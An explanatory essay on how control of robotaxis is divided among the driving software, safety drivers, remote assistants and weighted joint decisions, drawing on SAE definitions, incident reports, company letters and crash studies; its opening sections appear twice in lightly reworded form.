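# Who should control a robotaxi: the car, a safety driver, remote staff, or a weighted joint decision

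## What it means to control a robotaxi

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Passengers order one through an app, and in many services nobody sits at the steering wheel. The hardware and software that do the driving are called the automated driving system (ADS), or "the car" for short. An employee may still ride along, and Carnegie Mellon professor Phil Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that every company running uncrewed vehicles on public roads has remote operators of some kind. Who controls a robotaxi depends on which of these parties makes each decision and whose decision stands when they disagree.

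Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger turns into a street where a work crew set out cones an hour ago, closing the car's lane. The only way past is to cross the centre line into the oncoming lane, and the car stops. The software could plan a path round the cones and take it. If an employee is at the wheel, she could take over. Someone in a control room in another state could view the car's camera feeds and send it a path or, with the right equipment, steer it. The passenger could get out and walk. One of the crew could wave the car through. These people and the software may also disagree, for example if the worker waves the car through while its sensors detect a cyclist coming the other way.

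### The trip, the manoeuvre and the movement

Part of the confusion about control comes from lumping together decisions of very different size. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, is the field's reference vocabulary. It follows J. A. Michon's 1985 division of driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort, or, more plainly, the trip, the manoeuvre and the movement.

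Trip decisions cover where to go, when, and by which route. They take minutes and can often wait longer. In the street with the cones, a trip decision would be to turn back and go round the block, or to end the ride at the corner. The manoeuvre decision is whether to pass the cones or wait behind them. A driver in moving traffic has a few seconds to make such a choice, but a car that has already stopped may have a minute or more. Movement is steering, braking and accelerating, which SAE International describes in terms of "split-second reactions". If a worker steps backwards as the car edges past the cones, the brakes have to respond in a fraction of a second.

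These time scales limit who can usefully decide what. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 16 metres every second. If a person in a control room needs five seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar camera picture, the car will have travelled nearly 80 metres in that time. Nobody can supervise a moving car by giving advice at that pace. Remote advice therefore depends heavily on the software making the fast decision to stop, which gives a slower human time to think about the manoeuvre.

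Several parties can control the same car at once, each at a different level. For example, a passenger might choose the destination and a remote staff member might choose a path around traffic cones, while the software steers.

### What the SAE levels settle

The manoeuvre and the movement together make up the *dynamic driving task*, which is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. SAE International leaves the trip out of this task. SAE's levels, from 0 to 5, sort driving features by how much of the task a system performs and who steps in when the system cannot continue.

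For robotaxis the contrast that matters most is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 feature steers and sets the speed, but it recognises and responds to only some of what happens on the road. A human driver must watch for the rest, supervise the feature, and intervene when needed. That person remains the driver even while neglecting the job. At Level 4 the ADS performs the entire dynamic driving task, and the people on board are passengers who may sleep. (Level 3 lies between them: the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues an alert.)

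Level 4 applies only within an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. When the car is about to leave that domain, or a failure keeps it from driving reliably, the ADS must be able to perform the *fallback* by itself and bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. This might mean pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on, or stopping in the lane.

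The cones need not trigger a fallback. If roadworks fall within the car's operational design domain and nothing has broken, the ADS is still driving under SAE International's definition while the car waits for advice. If a sensor then fails, the car must perform the fallback whether or not the control room has answered.

A stop meant to minimize risk can still cause harm. In March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suddenly stopped in the streets of Wuhan, according to ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026), a newspaper report on new Chinese rules. The stoppage, attributed in the report to a "system error", trapped passengers for a time and disrupted traffic but caused no accidents or injuries. Whether the cars carried out a planned fallback or simply failed, the example counts against treating a stop as the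 safe answer to every disagreement.

The SAE levels do not fully determine who controls a robotaxi. They describe what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, and SAE International states that a Level 4 system on a test car remains Level 4, rather than becoming Level 2, when a test driver supervises it. Two identical robotaxis therefore have the same level even if one has an employee at the wheel who can overrule the software and the other has nobody aboard. A Level 4 car may also let a human perform the fallback, or may forbid this in order to reduce crash risk. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026), in a new edition published in September 2026, rewords the one-line descriptors and now describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". A car that meets this description can still give a human some say in its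 driving. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the taxonomy's evolution and the criticisms of it.

The 2021 edition of SAE International's J3016 strongly discourages saying loosely that a driver or a system "has control", because the word has different technical, legal and popular meanings. It recommends that anyone who does use the word state what authority the humans and the computers have.

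### Ability, authority, responsibility and liability

"Control" can refer to at least four things. *Ability* is having the means to change what the car does, which requires a view of the scene, a brake pedal or button, and enough time. *Control authority* is the right, built into the system, to have one's decision carried out when another party disagrees. *Responsibility* is moral and belongs to whoever can fairly answer for the outcome. *Liability* is what the law imposes, such as fines, damages or more severe penalties.

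The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children on the other side of the road. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a prompt about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

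The agent had the ability to answer a question, and as a remote assistant had no way to brake. Authority is harder to place. On paper the ADS was driving throughout. Yet the car had stopped correctly and moved only after the answer came, which suggests that a single word from Michigan was enough to release it. (The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the account in March.)

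Responsibility extends beyond the agent who gave the wrong answer, because other people wrote the prompt, chose what the agent would see, and decided how much one answer should count. A month earlier, Waymo had told the US road safety regulator that it was recalling the software of 3,067 vehicles. The regulator was already examining incidents of this kind at the time. As for liability, Texas law forbids drivers to pass a stopped school bus showing its signals, but who counts as the driver of an empty car is a question for lawyers. SAE International cautions that "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law than in its vocabulary.

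Koopman thinks cases like this one show that the idea of harmless advice is flawed. He cites a Waymo robotaxi that ran a red light in January 2024 on an incorrect command from a remote operator, after which a moped rider with a green light fell and slid. He counts a remote operator's decision as a driving decision if it can hurt someone on the road. The industry, he says, usually holds that the computer stays responsible for safety because the operator has no steering wheel. By Koopman's test, the Michigan agent was making a driving decision, and I see no other good way to describe it.

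## What it means to control a robotaxi

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Passengers order one through an app, and in many services nobody sits at the steering wheel. The hardware and software that do the driving are called the automated driving system (ADS), or "the car" for short. An employee may ride along, and the Carnegie Mellon professor Phil Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that every company running uncrewed vehicles on public roads has remote operators of some kind. Who controls a robotaxi depends on which of these parties makes each decision and whose decision stands when they disagree.

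Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger turns into a street where a work crew closed its lane with cones an hour ago. The only way past is over the centre line, into the oncoming lane, so the car stops. The software could plan a path round the cones and take it. If there is a safety driver, she could take over. Remote staff could look through the car's cameras and send it a path or, with the right equipment, steer it. The passenger could get out and walk. One of the crew could wave the car through, but the car's sensors might detect a cyclist coming the other way.

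### The trip, the manoeuvre and the movement

Part of the confusion about control comes from lumping together decisions of very different scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, is the field's reference vocabulary. It divides driving effort into strategic, tactical and operational, as J. A. Michon proposed in 1985. In plainer terms, these are the trip, the manoeuvre and the movement.

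Trip decisions cover the destination, timing and route. They take minutes and can often wait longer. In the street with the cones, turning back to go round the block or ending the ride at the corner would be a trip decision. The manoeuvre decision is whether to pass the cones or wait behind them. A driver in moving traffic has a few seconds for such a choice, but a stationary car may have a minute or more. Movement is steering, braking and accelerating, which SAE International associates with "split-second reactions". If a worker steps backwards as the car edges past the cones, the brakes have to respond in a fraction of a second.

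These time scales limit who can usefully decide what. At 35 miles per hour a car covers about 16 metres every second. If a person in a control room needs five seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar camera picture, the car will have travelled nearly 80 metres by then. Nobody can supervise a moving car by giving advice at that pace, so remote advice depends heavily on the car stopping first. The software makes the fast decision to halt, which gives a slower human time to think about the manoeuvre.

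Several parties can control the same car on the same stretch of road, each at a different level. For example, the passenger chooses the destination, a remote worker picks a path around traffic cones, and the software steers.

### What the SAE levels settle

The manoeuvre and the movement make up the *dynamic driving task*, the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. SAE International leaves the trip out of this task. Its levels, from 0 to 5, sort driving features by how much of the task the system performs and who takes over when it cannot continue.

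For robotaxis the contrast that matters most is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 feature steers and sets the speed, but it recognises and responds to only some of what happens on the road. A human driver must watch for the rest, supervise the feature and intervene when needed. That person remains the driver even while neglecting the job. At Level 4 the ADS performs the entire dynamic driving task, and the people on board are passengers who may sleep. (Level 3 lies between them: the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues an alert.)

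A Level 4 ADS drives the car only within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed it. When the car is about to leave that domain, or a failure keeps it from driving reliably, a person or the ADS must perform the *fallback*. At Level 4 the ADS must be able to do this by itself and bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or it might stop in its lane.

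If roadworks fall within the car's operational design domain and nothing has broken, the automated driving system (ADS) is still performing the driving task while the car is stopped and waiting for advice. The cones alone therefore don't trigger a fallback. If a sensor then fails, the car must perform the fallback whether or not the control room has answered.

Stopping a robotaxi to minimize risk can still cause harm. In March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped suddenly in the streets of Wuhan, according to ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026), a newspaper report on new Chinese rules. The stoppage, which the report attributes to a "system error", trapped passengers for a time and disrupted traffic but caused no accidents or injuries. Whether the cars carried out a planned fallback or simply failed,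 the episode is evidence against treating a stop as the safe answer to every disagreement.

The levels describe what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, so they do not fully determine who controls the car. SAE International states that a Level 4 system on a test car does not become Level 2 when a test driver supervises it. Two identical robotaxis therefore have the same level even if one has an employee at the wheel who can overrule the software and the other has nobody aboard. A Level 4 car may also let a human perform the fallback, or forbid it to reduce crash risk. In September 2026, SAE International's new edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026) added plainer one-line descriptors, which it distinguishes from the formal definitions. The new descriptor for Level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". A car can meet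 that description and still give a human some control. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the taxonomy evolved and the criticisms of it.

In the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International's committee strongly discouraged speaking loosely of a driver "having control", because the word has different technical, legal and popular meanings. It advised anyone who still uses the word to first state what authority the humans and the computers have.

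### Ability, authority, responsibility and liability

"Control" of a robotaxi can refer to at least four things. *Ability* is having the means to change what the car does: a view of the scene, a brake pedal or button, and enough time. *Control authority* is the right, built into the system, to have one's decision carried out when another party disagrees. *Responsibility* is moral and belongs to whoever can fairly answer for the outcome. *Liability* is what the law imposes, such as fines, damages or more severe penalties.

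A robotaxi can drive itself while a person in another state answers a question about the road ahead. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes such a case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

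The agent had the ability to answer a question but, as a remote assistant, no means of braking. Authority is harder to place. On paper the ADS was driving throughout. Yet the car had stopped correctly and moved only after the answer came, which suggests that a single word from Michigan was enough to release it. (The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the notice in March.)

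The agent gave a wrong answer, but other people share responsibility because they wrote the prompt, chose what the agent would see, and decided how much one answer should count. A month earlier, while the US road safety regulator was already examining similar incidents, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. On liability, Texas law forbids drivers to pass a stopped school bus that is showing its signals, but who counts as the driver of an empty car is a legal question. SAE International cautions that "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law than in its own vocabulary.

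Koopman thinks the idea of harmless advice is a fiction. He cites a January 2024 case in which a remote operator's incorrect command led a Waymo robotaxi to run a red light, and a moped rider with a green light then fell and slid. He says the industry usually holds that the computer stays responsible for safety because the remote person has no steering wheel. His test is whether that person's decision can hurt someone on the road. By that test, the agent in Michigan made a driving decision.

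The opposite mismatch also occurs, where remote staff have no chance to use whatever authority they hold. Koopman recounts that after a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, the car alerted its remote operations centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply, and dragged the person underneath it.

French and European rules divide control differently. According to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a remote operator under the French decree may instruct the car to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, or may acknowledge one that the system proposes. The automated driving system (ADS) still performs the dynamic driving task and is responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre, even when the human's instruction prevails. "Responsibility" here refers only to which tasks the ADS performs. An ADS cannot pay damages or lose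 a licence, so some person has to answer for it. Philosophers have proposed a requirement of meaningful human control for this purpose, but it does not specify whether that person ever touches a steering wheel.

### Who sees what, and how fast

"Safety driver" and "safety monitor" are industry terms; most of the other roles have a counterpart in J3016. A person can change roles during a trip, for example by switching from dispatching cars to steering one remotely. J3016 sets no response times for remote staff, so the speeds below are rough comparisons.

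| Role | What the person can see | What the person can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road directly, from the driver's seat, with the feel of the car's motion | Steer, brake, accelerate, take over the whole driving task | Almost at once when alert; more slowly after a long uneventful stretch |
| Safety monitor | The road directly, perhaps from a passenger seat | Stop the car or call for help; may have no wheel in reach | Almost at once for a stop |
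| Remote assistant | Camera pictures and data from the car, often only once a request arrives | Answer a question, propose a path, approve or refuse a manoeuvre | Seconds at best, since the person must first grasp the scene |
| Remote driver | Live pictures over a data link, without the feel of the car | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | Continuously, but late by the delay of the link, and not at all if it fails |
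| Remote monitor | Pictures or status reports from one or more cars | Watch, raise an alarm, step in unasked as far as the system allows | Depends on the link and on how many cars compete for attention |
| Passenger | The street through the windows, and whatever the car's screen shows | Choose the destination, request a stop, call support | The request is immediate; the ADS works out how to stop |

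The distinction between a remote assistant and a remote driver matters most in practice. In SAE International's example of assistance, a Level 4 car meets unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot proceed. A person elsewhere sends it a new path, which the car then drives by itself. In another example, an assistant sees through the cameras that the large object in the lane is an empty bag. Koopman adds harder tasks, such as reading the gestures of someone directing traffic, or judging whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light.

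Regulation partly determines what a remote assistant can see. Where a car's safety concept relies on a remote operator, EU rules summarised by the French Ministry for Transportation require cameras covering the inside of the car and its surroundings, and a way for passengers to call the operator. Training is less settled. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published best practices for how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants, which it describes as voluntary (AVSC, 2026).

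People outside the car can influence it without driving it. Under SAE International's definitions, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is creating a condition that the ADS senses, not acting as a remote driver. The same applies to the worker waving beside the cones, and the designers decide how much weight the ADS gives his wave.

### Four ways to divide authority

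In the simplest arrangement, one party always has the final say. A conventional taxi works this way, and so would a robotaxi whose software took no instructions about manoeuvres from anyone. If the software couldn't find a way round the cones, the car would wait.

Authority can instead pass from one party to another. For example, a remote driver can take over a stopped car, steer it past traffic cones and hand it back. Koopman wants human driving decisions to work this way, with either the computer or a qualified human driver fully in charge at any moment. Where remote driving is infeasible, which he expects to be often, he wants a safety driver in the car. The transfer is the weak point, because a person who asks for authority may not get it immediately. SAE International describes a Level 4 car in a tight curve that gives up the driving task only gradually, as the person shows through the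 steering wheel that he has fully re-engaged.

A veto lets one party block a decision without choosing what happens instead. An emergency stop lever lets passengers veto continuing, but the ADS still determines whether to pull over or stop in its path. A French remote operator who must acknowledge a proposed manoeuvre can veto it by not acknowledging it. The car can also veto a decision, as when the assistant approves the path round the cones but the car stays where it is because its sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, such a veto could have kept the car in place despite the agent's "No", provided the car's own detection of the flashing lights was definite enough. A veto usually keeps the car stationary, so its value depends on where the car is.

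The remaining option is to combine the judgements. In *shared control*, a human and an automated controller act on the vehicle's movement at the same time. Decisions about manoeuvres can be combined through *weighted co-decision*, a rule that weights each judgement by its reliability in the situation. Any such rule needs *arbitration*, a procedure for settling whose judgement counts, and for how much, when the parties disagree. Under a weighted rule, the answer from Michigan would have lowered the car's estimate of how likely it was that a school bus was loading, but the car would still have taken its camera evidence into account. Whether it would have remained stopped depends on the strength of that evidence, which the NTSB has not described, and on the weight the designers gave to the agent.

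The dispute over robotaxis is about which of these arrangements to adopt and which party it should favour. Some would give the car the final say because its sensors cover every direction and it reacts faster than a person can. Others want a safety driver on board because only someone at the wheel can both see the street directly and take over the driving at once. Supporters of remote staff argue that this arrangement brings human judgement to many cars without an employee in each. Passengers, road workers and police officers also have a claim because they are at the scene, and some of them bear the risk. Advocates of weighted co-decision argue that humans and machines make different mistakes, so a rule drawing on both could do better than either. They also have to explain who is responsible for a decision that no single party made.

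## The case for giving the car the final say

Almost every company that runs driverless vehicles in the United States says that people only advise the ADS, which makes the final decision. The companies put this in writing in early 2026, when seven of them answered Senator Edward Markey's questions about what their remote staff do and how far those staff can change a vehicle's path.

Remote specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can make suggestions, but Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the truck acts on them "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes remote help as data or advice "which the ADS [automated driving system] then decides whether to use or reject". For May Mobility, Nicole DuPuis writes that the ADS "always remains in control" and may reject, adjust or delay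 what an agent suggests. Christopher Nalevanko of Zoox tells Markey that the ADS determines "whether and how" to carry out any guidance.

Tesla and Waymo let people move the car in limited cases. According to Karen Steakley, Tesla's remote operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and never going faster than 10 mph. A Waymo tool lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

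In these letters, the car's final say is mostly a right to refuse. DuPuis explains that May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, so their approval may allow a manoeuvre that the software would not have made alone. The software can still decline to carry it out.

### How a request for help works

Suppose again that cones close the robotaxi's lane. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which describes the company's remote assistance, gives a similar example in which the cones are in an unusual pattern and the software cannot determine which lane they are meant to close.

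Remote help depends on the ADS detecting that something is unclear, though Waymo's software may also send a request as an extra check when it could confidently proceed. While the request is pending, the software keeps driving, which can mean creeping forward, waiting or stopping. Samuel Wempe writes that Motional's vehicles first make a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and most of the company's requests come from vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly. Often the problem goes away by itself, for example when a van moves and the view clears. McNamara says that Waymo's software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

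The request goes to a free agent certified for that type of question. Waymo's agents don't watch cars between requests, so this agent hasn't seen what led to it. She can look through the car's outside cameras, rewind the footage, and open a 3D display of what the software has detected around the car.

She may only need to say which lane the cones close. She can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Motional's software sends its own plan with the question, and the agent either approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. McNamara says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average at Waymo.

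The ADS then compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment. McNamara cites a recorded case in which an agent suggested a route and the software detected a cyclist about to cross it. The car waited until the road was clear, then backed up to make space. The agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. If the software finds no safe way to follow the advice, the car stays where it is, and the company may have to send someone to fetch it.

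This check should work well against a path that would hit a cyclist, because the car can measure the cyclist's position. It is weaker when the person has misread a scene, since the software may have sent the question because it could not interpret the scene itself. The Austin robotaxi passed a school bus after an agent's mistaken "No", even though it could reject advice like the rest of Waymo's fleet.

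Waymo's and May Mobility's answers to Markey don't show how often their software rejects advice. He asked how often the vehicles request help, how often the answer changes their plans, and in which incidents remote help played a part. Both companies treated all of this as confidential business information. Motional answered only the last question, and reported no crash or near miss to which remote help contributed. McNamara says Waymo tests every software release to check that the system refuses unsafe paths. He also cites a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which examined the training of agents and whether their work counts as assistance rather than driving. Outsiders can't learn from the tests or the audit how often the software accepts bad advice.

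### Speed, attention and a broken link

The most obvious argument for giving the car the final say is that it can react faster than remote staff can advise it. Their advice takes seconds to arrive, which is too slow to prevent a collision, so Waymo leaves braking and evasive action entirely to the automated driving system.

The software also has a wider view than any one person. Its cameras and laser sensors cover every direction at once, while a driver has to look away from the road ahead to check a mirror. A remote agent sees the street through the car's own cameras, so she has no extra information about where things are. She can help interpret the scene, which is why the companies want her to give advice rather than operate the brakes.

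Human fatigue is another reason to give the car the final say. McNamara lists distraction, fatigue and impairment as human errors that Waymo built its system to eliminate. The companies' staff rules suggest that the worry is real. May Mobility, for example, requires its agents to rest for ten minutes for every 75 minutes worked, even though they only give advice.

If a person in a control room held the final say, a network failure would also leave the car without its decision-maker, possibly in the middle of a junction. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe when a request goes unanswered, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox's vehicles can drive without any connection to remote staff, and Nalevanko adds that a robotaxi would not act on an agent's advice if it was based on an old picture and conflicted with current conditions. Interiano says that Aurora gives nobody outside the truck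 access to the steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder who broke into the remote system could not drive the truck either.

Finally, the arrangement leaves one party in charge. Wempe writes that control never passes from Motional's ADS to a person, which avoids a handover in which each side may assume the other is driving. Koopman disputes this argument because, by his test, the advice can itself be a driving decision. The companies can fairly reply that the ADS performs every movement, but an adviser's mistake can still cause harm.

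### Deciding before the emergency

There is also a moral argument for giving the car the final say. A person who swerves to avoid a child acts on reflex, so nobody can review that choice in advance. A company can decide beforehand how its software should act when protecting a cyclist means braking hard with a passenger on board. It can test the policy in simulation and on closed tracks, and outsiders can object to it before anyone is hurt. The same policy then applies to every pedestrian. Waymo (2026) says its system undergoes a formal safety review before deployment on public roads and that the acceptance criteria are public.

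This is a good argument for reviewing software, but it supports giving the software authority only over what the review covers. A system can meet the criteria for approval and still have the wrong priorities. In 2026 Waymo told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that its software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of construction zones. The company learned this from cars that had already driven into those zones. A software error can also affect every car that runs the software, whereas a careless driver endangers only the people near her. Waymo estimated that this defect was present in all 3,871 vehicles it recalled.

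But a company can also correct the whole fleet, and Waymo updated those vehicles in two weeks. The correction may not fix the problem, though. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the school bus violations that NHTSA is investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.

### The crash record

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that a car with the final say can drive safely. The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and compares eleven types of crash with human benchmarks based on police-reported crashes and the miles people drove.

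The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate was 96 per cent lower than the human rate for those with any reported injury (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent lower for those in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98 per cent). Its rate of single-vehicle injury crashes was also lower by a statistically significant amount. Waymo's rate was not significantly higher for any of the eleven crash types.

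A confidence interval accounts for chance in the crash counts, but it does not show whether the human benchmark is fair. Waymo's own staff built the benchmark and the company supplied the mileage, which is a reason to look for outside checks.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The researchers started from the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. Many of these describe scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read each account and judged which crashes would have led a reasonable person to call the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

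That result rests on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A rough calculation that allows for chance but treats the human rate as exact puts the reduction between 59 and 75 per cent. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often, which is evidence against the idea that cautious robotaxis simply get hit from behind instead.

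Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the driving population. Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles and human drivers. This method cannot show which group crashes less, but the results agree with the fall in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo's researchers reported.

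The record is strong, and by June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. However, two things limit what we can conclude from it about who should have the final say.

One limit of the crash data is that they don't separate the car's own decisions from those made with remote help. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier study of 7.1 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, defines "rider-only" driving as having no human driver in the vehicle or at a distance. This excludes remote driving but not remote advice. The federal data don't make the separation either. Teoh and colleagues explain that the reports use one code for a remote operator, whether that person steers or advises. In their sample, the code appeared only on crashes of Cruise, a former Waymo rival. Every driverless Waymo crash carried the code for no operator,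 although Waymo has agents on duty at all times.

The crash record therefore comes from cars that can request help. Nobody has run the same fleet on the same streets without that help, so nobody knows how many crashes the cars would have had alone. Advice may make little difference, since the software resolves many requests before an answer arrives. But the requests that do need an answer probably come from the hardest scenes, where a single decision matters most. The record is therefore not evidence for removing the remote advisers, though this does only limited harm to the companies' case, because they are defending a car that takes advice and can refuse it.

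The other limit is that neither comparison measures how the cars would do on freeways. The Waymo figures use human benchmarks for surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways. Teoh and colleagues left freeways out because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in the years they studied.

### Closed lanes

Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025. Its first reported entries into closed roadworks came the next spring. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on April 11 and 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

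Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs, with police in the distance. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo stopped freeway driving again, decided June 8 to issue a recall, and began returning to freeways on June 25. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered a construction zone.

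The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three robotaxis drove into roadworks on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a robotaxi on Interstate 280 tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

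On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the deficiencies. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

On November 19, Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, and another recall over police hand signals. As of November 30, it still had no final remedy for the closed lanes, and its cars were carrying passengers on city streets as usual. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its cars entering closed lanes that autumn. That is somewhat reassuring, but the cars were driving at speed where people work on foot.

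There is a fair case that these failures show only that Waymo drew its operational design domain too widely, not that the car should lack authority. The failures came from freeways, which Waymo had added recently and which the crash comparisons don't cover. Taking freeways out of the domain removes the danger and leaves the car with the final say on city streets. Waymo took a similar step in the spring after a problem with flooded roads. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on the software.

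Limits on where a car may drive are harder to enforce when they change. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce, because the route-planning software can leave them out. A ban on closed lanes is much harder. Planned closures can go on the map, but a crew may close a lane earlier than announced or move its cones during the night. The car then has to recognise the closure to know that it has reached the edge of its domain, and this is the ability that failed. The events of November fit this explanation. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo changed its operating domain to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures, and that three more cars drove through coned-off sections three days later, on November 9.

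The software's priorities may also be at fault. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car with the wrong priorities could detect the cones and drive between them anyway. The flood defect is a clearer example of software detecting a hazard and continuing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

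Giving remote assistants the final say would not have helped much. They respond to requests from the car, and a car that has missed a closure does not send one. To intervene, someone would have had to be watching the road already. The car's ability to reject bad advice, which the companies' letters present as the main safeguard, was also irrelevant, because Waymo traces these entries into closures to its software and not to anything an agent told the car.

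The cars' entries into closed lanes count against letting the software alone judge whether it is still inside its domain. Strictly speaking, it was never the only judge, because Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving in the spring and the DMV did so in November. But both acted after cars had entered the roadworks, and keeping a car out required a decision in the last few seconds before the cones. A stronger defence of the car would need figures for how many freeway miles the cars drove in the period when these entries happened and how often human drivers make the same mistake. Until Waymo has a fix, it is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

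## The case for a safety driver on board

Only someone who is already watching the road can stop a robotaxi that has missed a lane closure. That is a safety driver's job.

### What a person in the car adds

A safety driver sees and hears the street directly and feels the car move. If a robotaxi on a freeway heads for a gap between two cones, she can see the workers beyond them and feel that the car isn't slowing down. Unlike a remote driver, she can brake without waiting for a data link.

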